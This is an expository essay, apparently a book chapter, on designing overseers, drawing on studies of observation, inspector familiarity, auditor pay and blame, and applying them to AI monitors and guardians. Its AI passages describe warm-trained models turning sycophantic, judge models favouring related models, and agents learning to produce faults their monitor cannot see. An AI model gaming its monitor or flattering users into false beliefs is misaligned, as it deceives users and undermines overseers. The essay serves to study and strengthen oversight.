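| Nobody | 106 | 9 (8%) |
| A person, reading quietly | 95 | 2 (2%) |
| A robot with a moving head | 219 | 15 (7%) |

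The person deterred almost everyone from taking snacks, and the robot had little apparent effect. The robot attracted attention, and some people took its presence as a challenge. One student had a friend turn it around so he could take a cookie. Another told his friend, "It's not listening. It's a robot, we could take a cookie." Forlizzi and colleagues suggest that a robot can make people feel watched without making them feel judged. They ran no significance tests because so few people took anything. Of the 15 snacks taken beside the robot, 13 were taken in one of its three sessions.

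In *Cheating with robots*, Petisca, Esteves and Paiva compared two ways for a robot to behave. Their 72 participants silently guessed whether the top or the bottom of a virtual die would show the higher number, rolled it, and only then reported their guess. They played 20 rounds, and a high enough score won 5 euros. Some played alone, some with a robot that stared at them in silence, and some with a robot that watched them but also explained the game and announced their score.

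People who were alone reported guessing correctly 59% of the time, compared with 58% beside the talking robot and 53% beside the silent one. The differences between the three groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.355), so they don't show that the silent robot reduced cheating, even though only its group was statistically indistinguishable from honest guessing. The die was also rigged so that the higher number was on the bottom in 12 of the 20 throws, so an honest person who tended to guess "bottom" would have scored above 50%.

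Petisca and colleagues think the robot's scripted speech may have shown people that it wasn't clever enough to catch them, while they couldn't tell what the silent robot could do. This would also fit the results from the common area, where people could test the robot and see that nothing happened. The settings differed in other ways too. Laboratory participants were alone with the robot, while people passing the sweets were often with friends and sometimes copied someone who had already taken one. A robot in a laboratory may also remind people of the researchers who put it there.

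These samples are so small, though, that the studies could disagree by chance alone. The evidence that a human presence discourages cheating is stronger, since it comes from both the Zurich experiments and the table of sweets. Designers who need to deter cheating shouldn't rely on a machine's presence to do it.

The researchers designed all of these laboratory tasks so that nobody could prove an individual had cheated. Real AI overseers can often check whether someone has. If software compares an expenses claim with the card statement, people have a reason to be honest even if the software doesn't feel like a present observer. Access to the evidence may therefore prevent more cheating than a friendly voice or a pair of eyes on a screen.

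### Telling a computer something embarrassing

The evidence suggests that people disclose more when they think they are talking to a machine. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had people take part in a health-screening interview with an animated character on a screen. They told some participants that a person was controlling the character and others that it was automated. Those who thought it was automated reported less fear of revealing things about themselves, tried less hard to make a good impression and showed sadness more openly. Observers also rated them as more willing to disclose.

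The interviewer on the screen was an animated character in both cases, so the difference came from what people believed about who was behind it. The study measured openness and didn't verify the answers, so it can't show how many extra problems a computer would uncover. People may also think differently about computers now. In 2014, "it's only a computer" suggested nobody was listening, but someone who expects a chatbot to store the conversation or pass it to an employer has less reason to speak freely.

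These findings fit well with the coin tosses. People who worry less about what someone thinks of them are freer both to claim nine wins out of ten and to admit that they have been crying every night. The link is a reasonable inference, but no experiment here tested both kinds of honesty on the same people.

Some questions involve both embarrassment and a practical gain from lying. A programmer who approved an AI agent's code without reading it would be embarrassed to admit this, and could save an afternoon's work by lying. It's hard to predict whether the programmer would be more truthful with a manager or with a piece of software, so the designer would do better to look for a record of which files the programmer opened.

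### Clean hands in front of the auditor

An overseer who makes people behave better does some good, but may get a false idea of how they usually behave. Hospitals have this problem with hand-washing, which they often measure by sending auditors to a ward to count how often staff wash their hands.

Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance Monitoring*, electronically recorded every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers on two hospital units and tracked where the auditors were. (The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that someone is watching.) Staff used the hallway dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. The increase began after the auditor arrived, so it wasn't caused by auditors turning up at busy times. Use inside patients' rooms didn't change significantly.

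The dispensers counted uses, not the times someone should have washed, so they can't show the true compliance rate. They do show that the auditors' figures described behavior in the hallway only while an auditor was there. Even an auditor who perfectly recorded every event they saw would have missed most failures, because those happened elsewhere or at other times. Adding more auditors of the same kind would make the figures more precise but leave the same bias.

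### What to expect from an AI overseer

Suppose the old man with the payment guardian also has a paid carer, who visits each day and records her own hours. Her agency wants an AI system to help check that the visits take place and go well. How she responds will depend on whether she can see the system, has to report to it remotely, or doesn't know it is there.

If the agency puts a visible device in the kitchen, she will probably be more careful there, at least at first, but the robot studies give little basis for estimating how much. The effect may fade once she learns what the device misses, and Hoffman and colleagues expected people to ignore a robot that was there only to discourage cheating. Keeping its abilities vague might delay this, but that plan could easily fail because she will work beside the device every day. The agency also shouldn't use the kitchen recordings to judge what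 happens in the bedroom.

A remote system might be an app where the carer types in her hours. The agency should expect more exaggeration than if she told a coordinator by telephone, and some of the claims will be bolder. It could have a person take the hours, or compare them with an independent record such as the front door lock's log. But if the app asks whether she forgot the old man's tablets, she may answer more frankly than she would to the coordinator, as long as she doesn't expect the coordinator to read her answer and blame her. It might make sense to have a person collect claims for payment and software collect admissions of error.

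A sensor that she hasn't noticed won't change her behaviour, so its record will better reflect an ordinary visit, but it won't prevent anything unless someone acts on what it finds. She will learn about the sensor once the agency confronts her with the results, and she may resent having been watched in secret. The agency could instead tell her that it will check some visits without saying which. That might preserve some deterrence while giving a fairer sample, although none of these experiments tested it.

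These predictions wouldn't carry over to an AI agent that did the carer's paperwork, because they depend on how much people care what others think of them and whether people know they are being watched. To find out whether a monitor changes an agent's behaviour, the agency would have to give the agent the same tasks with and without any sign of the monitor and compare the results.

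## Keeping familiarity from softening the overseer's judgement

Suppose a coordinator takes a carer's hours by telephone each week to discourage exaggeration. After a year, the coordinator may like the carer too much to question an odd entry. Or the entries may have been fine for so long that the coordinator barely checks them, or the carer may have learned that the coordinator only asks about weekends. In each case the record would show fewer problems, and nobody could tell from it which of these had happened.

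A coordinator who goes easy on a carer because they are friends has been captured, since she has begun to serve the carer's interests. Capture doesn't require a bribe. An overseer may hope for a job with the people she oversees, or may just come to see problems the way they do. A coordinator who has stopped reading closely hasn't been captured, because she would still report a false entry if she noticed it. Nor has a coordinator whose habits the carer has learned. She may be as careful as on her first day, but miss the false entries because the carer now makes them on weekdays to avoid her checks.

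These problems need different remedies. A checklist may help a bored overseer but won't stop one who wants to protect a friend. Asking about random days would keep the carer from guessing which days will come up. Rotation is the obvious answer because replacing the coordinator deals with all of these problems at once, but it also loses whatever the coordinator had learned.

### Restaurant inspectors in Florida

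Florida's restaurant inspectors arrive unannounced and usually return to the same places. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) covers 426,831 of their inspections between 2003 and 2010, made by 358 inspectors at about 61,000 restaurants. In 27% of these visits, the inspector had never inspected that restaurant before. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 9.36 violations on average, 27% more than the 7.38 reported by returning inspectors.

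The number of violations reported rose again whenever another new inspector arrived, which suggests that it had not fallen just because restaurants fixed what the last inspector found. Real improvements would not vanish on that day. Jin and Lee also checked whether the state had sent new inspectors to the dirtiest restaurants. They looked at cases where a new inspector came because others in the district had retired or joined, which no single restaurant could influence, and new inspectors still reported more violations.

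Inspectors also differ a great deal in strictness and in what they care about. After adjusting for this, Jin and Lee found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They attribute this mostly to attention. An inspector new to a kitchen has to look everywhere, whereas a returning inspector tends to go back to the places where she found problems. Jin and Lee inferred this from the pattern of violations and did not measure attention directly.

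They also argue that restaurants learn what their usual inspector looks for. If she is strict about bathrooms but relaxed about food temperature, restaurants will keep their bathrooms clean but neglect their fridges, and a new inspector will find the fridges too warm. Their own estimates give this plausible argument little support. When a new inspector was 65% stricter than the last one, the mismatch added only about 1.9% to the critical violations she found. Of the other two categories of violation, one showed no clear difference and the other showed the opposite effect.

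Jin and Lee rule out capture based on how the inspections work, without testing for it directly. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, and the average fine was $861. A separate branch of the agency set the fines, and restaurants could appeal, so an owner had little to gain from winning over the inspector. An owner who meant to bribe one would also have had good reason to do it on the first visit.

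This is a good argument against bribery but a weaker one against sympathy. An inspector who likes the cook might overlook a cracked tile regardless of the fine. The timing of the fall is better evidence that friendship wasn't the main cause. Most of it had happened by an inspector's second visit, when she had normally met the staff only once, about six months earlier. For critical violations, the model predicts a drop of 0.29 per inspection between the first and second visits and only 0.013 between the second and third.

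Among returning inspectors, each further visit lowered the count by another 0.7–1.8%. Jin and Lee think slackness is the most likely reason. Growing sympathy would produce the same pattern in their data, although over a few visits it could explain only a small part of the gap.

### Factory auditors who come back

Clothing and electronics brands often hire auditing companies to check whether their suppliers use child labour, lock fire exits or underpay workers. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 compared with 6.5 in the average audit. The comparison accounts for differences between factories and for the fact that violations tend to fall with each successive audit.

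This effect is much smaller than the one in Florida. One reason may be that many factory audits used teams, so a returning auditor often worked alongside people who had never seen the factory. Short and colleagues did not test that explanation, and they say they can't identify how familiarity lowers the count. An auditor who knows the managers might be searching less, excusing more of what she finds, or rechecking the same things as last time.

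Each extra training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so two courses would roughly offset the effect of a returning auditor if both relationships are causal. Short and colleagues still advise brands to insist on regular rotation. Few of the audit-company managers they interviewed worried about sending the same auditor back, and several said this made audits quicker and cheaper.

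### Deference at the New York Fed

Neither of those studies found clear evidence of capture, perhaps because restaurant and factory inspectors spend little time with the people they inspect. Supervisors of the largest American banks spend far more time with the people they oversee. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision.

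Beim's 2009 report described a culture too averse to risk to respond quickly to new problems. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), the report said a number of people believed supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference" and had therefore been less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim says senior officers asked him to remove that remark but offered no argument for doing so, and he refused.

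The report relies on what people said after a disaster, when everyone knew which warnings had mattered, and it can't show how much more a less deferential staff would have caught. Still, the supervisors described holding back from pursuing problems rather than being bored, and better checklists would not have changed that reluctance.

Three weeks is also too short to build up much loyalty to a bank, so the supervisor was probably describing habits that newcomers picked up from colleagues. If so, rotating individuals would do little, because each replacement would join the same office and learn the same habits. The supervisors' organisational independence from the banks didn't prevent the deference that Beim's interviewees described.

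### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. These resident inspectors work at the site full time. They walk through the plant, observe the control room, watch tests and read the operator's reports of equipment problems. To avoid capture, the NRC keeps them as its own employees and limits how long they may stay at one site.

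The worst known failure of this arrangement was discovered in March 2002 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. Workers found that leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten a hole about the size of a pineapple into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the coolant. The corrosion had taken years, and resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout.

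Boric acid had collected on the lid, and rust particles kept clogging the filters of a radiation monitor. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the case in 2004 and concluded that NRC inspectors knew of some of these signs but didn't recognise what they meant. The inspectors had little training in this kind of corrosion, the NRC regarded the plant as a good performer, and the operator had given the NRC inaccurate information.

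This looks more like the attention problem in Florida, made worse by a good reputation, and is not good evidence of capture. When a filter clogs at a plant that everyone considers well run, people are likely to treat it as a maintenance nuisance. An inspector new to the plant might have asked more questions, but could also have missed the answer without training in boric acid corrosion, which rotating the residents sooner would not have supplied.

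In NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025), a decision of 16 September, the Commission approved raising the limit on resident inspectors' stays from seven years to ten, citing continued difficulty in filling the posts. It also told staff to assess later how well this and other changes had worked for recruitment. In June 2026, NRC's *Inspection Manual Change Notice 26-028* (2026) made the same extension for resident inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities and added guidance on staying objective.

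Under changes the NRC (2026) announced in March, outside teams from its regional offices will also visit plants less often and in smaller numbers. Each operating plant will keep at least two resident inspectors, who will carry out more narrowly targeted inspections. Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) reports that the proposed changes would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. The NRC justifies the changes by citing the industry's strong safety record and the need to concentrate on what matters most for safety.

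Each change may be defensible, since an unfilled post leaves no one to catch problems and regional visits are costly. But together they let resident inspectors grow more familiar with a plant while fewer outsiders check it. The guidance on objectivity addresses the risk from familiarity only if inspectors can notice their own judgement drifting, and Davis-Besse suggests they may not.

### What rotation throws away

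A resident inspector with nine years at a plant knows which pump noises are normal. A replacement has to learn this, and may meanwhile investigate harmless noises or miss a real change. Bank supervisors seem to have had such useful local knowledge, since banks took more risk after their local supervisory offices closed. Rotation also costs money. Florida's inspectors mostly cover areas near their homes, and Jin and Lee point out that sending them further afield would mean more travel and fewer inspections.

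Financial auditing offers a better test of rotation, because regulators in many countries require it. In the United States, the partner who leads a company's audit must hand over to another partner after five years, but the audit firm can stay. Supporters expect the new partner to notice what the old one had come to accept, while opponents think the newcomer will make mistakes before learning the business.

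Gipper, Hail and Leuz tested both expectations in 2021 with data from the American audit regulator. On average, they found no decline in audit quality over a partner's term and little sign that a fresh look improved it. Rotation did have costs, as audit teams worked more hours at the start of a partner's term than later, while fees rose over the term. Firms also appeared to work hard to prevent disruption at the handover, which may be why so little went wrong.

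But nearly every partner in that research left by year five, so it offers little evidence about partners who stay much longer. In 2006, Carey and Simnett reported on Australian companies from a time when partners there could stay. Partners who had served a struggling client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that it might not survive. The two findings are compatible if judgement softens slowly, though they come from different countries and use different measures of quality. I would not infer a safe number of years from them.

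Rotation can also mean replacing the whole organisation, which might help where new staff learn deference from their colleagues. Short and colleagues mention that California's greenhouse-gas rules require companies to change the firm that verifies their emissions every six years. The new firm starts without the old one's files or working knowledge, so more is lost than when only individual staff rotate.

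Jin and Lee used their estimates to simulate rotation in Florida. If the state had assigned inspectors at random within each district, more than 80% of visits would have been by someone new, and inspectors would have reported 11–18% more violations. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one would have raised the number of reported violations by at least twelve times as much as rotation did. This was a simulation rather than a trial, and the strictest inspector may be reporting trivial violations. Still, the results suggest that an agency worried about missed violations should look at how its inspectors differ before rotating them.

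Reminders may keep an inspector attentive without reassigning her and losing her knowledge of the kitchen. Florida also gave its inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations. *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (Jin and Lee, 2013) found that the device led to 11% more detected violations, close to the lower end of what random assignment achieved in the simulation.

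### What familiarity means for an AI overseer

An AI monitor's nearest equivalents to familiarity are a friendly manner its developers trained into it, a stored history with one person, and a close relationship to the AI system whose work it checks. The monitor doesn't make friends or get bored, but a designer can reproduce the effect of boredom by having it check an agent less after a run of good results.

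Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effects of a friendly manner directly. They trained each of five language models, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to sound warmer. For training they used 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, which another model had rewritten to be more caring and informal while keeping the content the same. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions on medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

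The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of questions, depending on the task. On average, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points. The study's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average, so the lower figure is the better guide to ordinary questions. The gap between warm and original models changed with what the user added:

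| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

A typical test message came from someone who felt down and thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the mistake, while the warm one offered sympathy and agreed. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to endorse whatever the user believes.

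Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and some did better. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), had run this check on only two models. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

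Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. The models date from 2024, and companies now use more elaborate training than the researchers did, so the size of the effect in current products is unknown. The researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warm will have this effect.

Warmth also differs somewhat from familiarity. Each question came from a stranger, and the gap didn't change significantly when users expressed closeness to the model. The study therefore shows that training a model to be warm can soften its answers, but not whether a year of conversations would soften them further.

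The result is still worrying for the old man's payment guardian. A fraud victim is often frightened or lonely and believes something false, such as that the caller works for his bank. The warm models did worst in similar conditions. His family may choose a guardian because it is kind to him, but that kindness could make it less likely to tell him he is wrong. This is an inference from quiz questions, since nobody in the study was being defrauded.

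### Models that judge related models

Companies often use one language model to grade or check another's output because people are slow and expensive. Research since 2024 has repeatedly found that models used this way tend to favour their own writing over comparable writing by others. Work from 2025 found that they also tend to favour related models, for instance when one has learned from the other's output, and models that make similar mistakes.

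Some of a model's preference for its own answers is deserved. A strong model often rates its own answer highest because that answer is the best, and researchers who only count preferences will mistake this for bias. Tests that use questions with a known right answer avoid this problem, and they show that a judge sometimes prefers its own answer even when that answer is wrong.

The judge need not be protecting anyone, so it would be misleading to call this capture. If two models learned from similar material, a flaw in one model's work may look normal to the other. The result is much the same in practice as when an inspector has trained under the chef. The programmers described earlier who asked an AI agent to review its own code were relying on the reviewer least likely to see the fault.

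Using a checker from a different supplier should help, but perhaps less than expected, because many companies train on overlapping text and some use other companies' models to produce training material. Planting faults in the work would show whether the second model catches the ones the first model misses.

An AI agent could also learn what its monitor looks for, as the Florida restaurants may have done with their inspectors. If developers use the monitor's verdicts to train the agent, they reward it for work that passes. Some of that work will be better, but some may just have faults that the monitor can't see. To tell these apart, developers can keep one monitor out of training and use it only for checking, but the agent then can't learn from what that monitor finds.

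### Choosing what to renew

For human overseers, the length of the stay matters less than whether someone unfamiliar with the place also inspects it. A plant can keep a resident inspector for ten years and still have a visiting team inspect the same equipment without first reading the resident's conclusions. This costs two sets of wages, and the visitors will raise some alarms that the resident could have quickly explained. But it keeps knowledge that rotation would lose, so it is probably the better choice where the work takes years to learn. Where a newcomer can do the job within weeks, as with recording the carer's hours, the agency can just swap coordinators.

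Neither measure deals with deference that a whole office shares. A visiting team that reports to the same managers as the resident may have learned the same habits. An organisation that suspects this needs reviewers from elsewhere.

A fresh look is much easier to get with software. A company can start a second copy of a monitor with no record of earlier conversations and give it only the payment or the code to check. The old man's account of how nice the caller was won't affect the copy's judgement, but the copy will have every blind spot that the first one got from its training. Replacing the model with an unrelated one addresses both the familiarity and the blind spots, but the company must then test the replacement from the beginning, and it may be worse at the job.

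A designer can also limit what the guardian remembers about its user. A guardian that keeps no record of when the old man is lonely has less to influence him with, and less reason to humour him. But if it also forgets his payments, it will question the gardener's bill every spring, and he may start to ignore it. It will also miss a fraud that begins with £20 and grows over six months. The sensible compromise is to let the guardian keep a record of his payments but not his moods, and to have a copy of it that has never talked to him check any large transfer to someone new.

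## Deciding who appoints, pays and hears the overseer

An overseer with full access and no ties to the people it watches can still have a reason to report what its paymaster wants. For example, whoever runs the old man's guardian would also choose the settings for a fresh copy of it. If that is a bank that loses customers when it holds up their payments, it could set both copies to let doubtful payments through, and the second check would add little.

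Changing who pays the overseer doesn't require moving it further away. An experiment in India changed who appointed and paid a group of auditors but kept them as close to the work as before.

### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. When the experiment began in 2009, each factory hired and paid its own audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler chimney, and reported to both the factory and the state pollution regulator.

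Auditors needed technical degrees, the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Rotation did not solve the problem, because each new firm also depended on the factory for its fee.

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At the average fee, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

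To find out, the researchers used back-checks, in which someone else repeats part of an overseer's work to test whether the report was true. Independent engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points in the factories. For particulates (soot and dust) from the chimney, their readings looked nothing like the auditors':

| Particulate reading | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
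|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just under it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| Further below | 20% | 22% |

The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit but real pollution did not, so the auditors must have been making up many of their figures. A reading slightly below the limit keeps a factory out of trouble and looks less suspicious than a very low one. Across all the pollutants, 56% of back-checks were within the limit, while the auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher.

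### Changing the paymaster

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed audit system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as usual.

In the reformed group, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, slightly more than an honest audit cost. The colleges rechecked a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit, and the auditors knew this could happen.

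In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant and divided it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the back-check readings varied:

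(auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation

If an auditor reported 140, the back-check found 200 and the standard deviation was 100, the score would be −0.6. The researchers averaged these scores for water and for air, then averaged the two results. A final score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a careless auditor could score well by luck. But averaging also keeps daily changes in pollution from hurting an honest auditor's score, while still exposing an auditor who always reports too little.

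The auditors in both groups had the same access. They visited the same kinds of factory, sampled the same pipes and chimneys, and sent their reports to the same two readers. Yet the excess of false compliance fell by about 80% in the reformed group, from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some of the excess remained, and for particulates, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

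Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more violations at factories under the reformed system. The result therefore can't be explained by more honest firms signing up for the reformed system. The Gujarat auditors, at least, could report much more honestly when they no longer needed the factory's business, although some earlier researchers had argued that auditors who become involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

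The factories in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The drop was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the factories had a history of violations.

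Only the worst polluters seem to have cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator rarely threatened severe penalties for small violations. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Better auditing alone therefore gave a factory slightly over the limit little reason to change.

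### Why the parts of the reform are hard to separate

Every reformed factory got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues would have needed far more factories to test them separately. They also argue that some parts would do little alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, a firm known for leniency would get more work, even with central payment or back-checks. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

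Auditors reported gradually less pollution at the reformed factories during the first year. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution they reported there jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no such jump at the other factories. This suggests that the bonus made reports more honest, though something else could have changed at the same time.

Weaker evidence suggests that back-checks improved reporting on their own. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also back-checked some factories under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. Auditors who had recently been checked this way then reported more accurately at other factories under that system.

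The experiment lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have begun colluding with the auditors if it had run longer. Pollution is also unusually easy to check because a second person can measure it. A bank examiner's view that the managers are careless is harder to check, and paying examiners to agree with a second examiner could lead them to guess what that examiner will say.

Back-checking an AI monitor means having someone else examine a random sample of its decisions, including the cases it passed as safe. Checking only its alarms would miss unsafe cases that it passed, and false passes were the problem in Gujarat. Even a modest sample can deter repeated lying. If each visit has an independent one-in-five chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsifies ten visits has an 11% chance of avoiding all the checks (0.8¹⁰). Random checks are much worse at finding rare failures. If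 one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, rechecking 1,000 random payments will turn up no fraud about nine times in ten, even if the guardian misses every fraudulent payment. To test for rare failures, the operator would need to plant test cases.

A supplier that chooses and pays for the monitor of its own AI agent is in the same position as the factories, and so is an AI company that pays its own evaluators. The customer could choose the monitor instead, or an industry fund could assign one. Nobody has tested these arrangements for AI the way Duflo and colleagues tested them for pollution audits.

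### Answering to someone

Under the old system, Gujarat's auditors reported to the regulator every year on a standard form. They had little reason to worry about the regulator's response, since it thought the audits were unreliable and mostly gave them only a formal review. They had more reason to worry about the factories, which could hire other auditors.

The political scientist Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a manager, a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing a log for anyone to read isn't enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Consequences must be possible, but they don't have to occur or come from the forum. For example, an ombudsman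 often can't punish an agency but can report it to a parliament that can.

A designer can apply Bovens's definition by asking to whom the overseer must explain itself and who can punish it. A third question, which isn't part of the definition, is who gets the blame when the overseer fails. It is often someone who had no say in the first two. The answers in practice may also differ from those in the rules. In Gujarat, the regulator had the formal power to punish auditors, but auditors responded mainly to the factories' power over them.

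### When having to justify a judgement helps

Overseers might think harder if they knew they would have to defend their conclusions, but this would not necessarily make them less biased. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when such accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. A later review by Hall (2015) cites the paper as showing that accountability can either reduce bias or increase it. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

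The kind of accountability that helps is fairly specific. People need to know before they make up their minds that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They also shouldn't feel pressure to defend something they have already said. Someone who knows what the boss thinks can save effort by agreeing. Otherwise, they have to imagine possible objections and check their reasoning against them. If the questions come only after people have committed themselves, they tend to look for ways to defend their answer.

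City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, a commentary on a book by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, adds that the audience should seem well informed and interested in accuracy. It also reports Haidt's objection that Tetlock's studies left out self-interest and strong emotion. This is a serious limitation for oversight, because an auditor whose income depends on a clean report has a reason to write one no matter how carefully readers question it. Fixing how the auditor is paid should therefore come first.

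Experienced professionals can also respond to accountability differently from laboratory volunteers. *Do the Right Thing* put staff from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Holding them accountable didn't always make them rely on the most accurate information. It could also lead them to favour information that the people they answered to would accept.

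Telling an organisation to make its overseers accountable therefore leaves most of the decisions open. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list some of these decisions for intelligence analysts. Analysts might answer to equals or to superiors, and the audience might judge how they reached a conclusion or only whether it was right.

A company can easily tell a reviewer at the start that someone will question the report, and have the reviewer write down a conclusion before learning what the managers hope for. Hiding the readers' views from the reviewer is harder, because most managers plainly want good news. A reader from another department, chosen after the reviewer has finished, would give fewer hints.

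These studies are about people, so they don't show whether an AI overseer reasons better when it expects questions. It still seems sensible to hide from the overseer what its reader hopes to hear, because the warm models in the previous section readily agreed with users' mistaken beliefs.

### Blame when overseer and overseen share the work

An overseer who works alongside the people or AI agents they oversee usually ends up helping them. If a programmer helps revise an AI agent's plan and the plan fails, the programmer is overseeing a decision that was partly their own. Whoever is being overseen can say the overseer approved the plan, and the overseer can say nobody mentioned the problem.

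In practice, the blame often falls on whoever was closest to the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that crushes in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and the instrument they relied on was misleading. Managers had also put off dealing with a pipe that had been clogging for weeks. Early newspaper headlines blamed human error.

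The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board, were in a similar position. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped warning of a stall. Whenever a pilot did lower the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

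When a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down and may have been watching a video. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's automatic braking was off while that software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

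The people at the controls made mistakes in all three cases, but Elish argues that designers and managers also shaped what happened and drew less of the blame. She chose the cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common it is, and she writes about public blame more than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer. The accidents had come to light slowly, and by then months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer.

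People's attention and skills fade while a machine does the work, so someone who has to take over at the last moment is in an especially weak position. Making that person the overseer may protect the company more than the people it serves. Before naming an overseer, a designer should check whether that person could notice a failure and stop it in the time available. If not, they need better information or more authority, or someone else should be responsible for the failure. It also helps to record who approved each important decision and what they knew at the time, before anyone has a reason to remember it differently.

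### A named operator for an AI guardian

An AI guardian can give an explanation of what it did, but a log of what it saw and when it acted is better evidence. Punishing a guardian makes no sense, because although its developer can retrain it or switch it off, it has no money or licence to lose. The duty therefore has to rest on an operator, a person or company that can change how the guardian works and will lose something if the guardian fails.

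Suppose the old man's guardian sends his daughter 40 alerts a month, nearly all of them false. At three in the morning it sends a real one about a payment, and she sleeps through it. The company should answer for how many alerts it chose to send and for not holding back the payment, even though it warned her. His daughter should answer only for what she agreed to do and could have done. The company should name a manager who can change the alert settings, and give the family that manager's contact details.

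Naming someone as responsible doesn't help if it is the wrong person. Elish points out that US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. These rules name someone, but the pilot can't redesign the autopilot.

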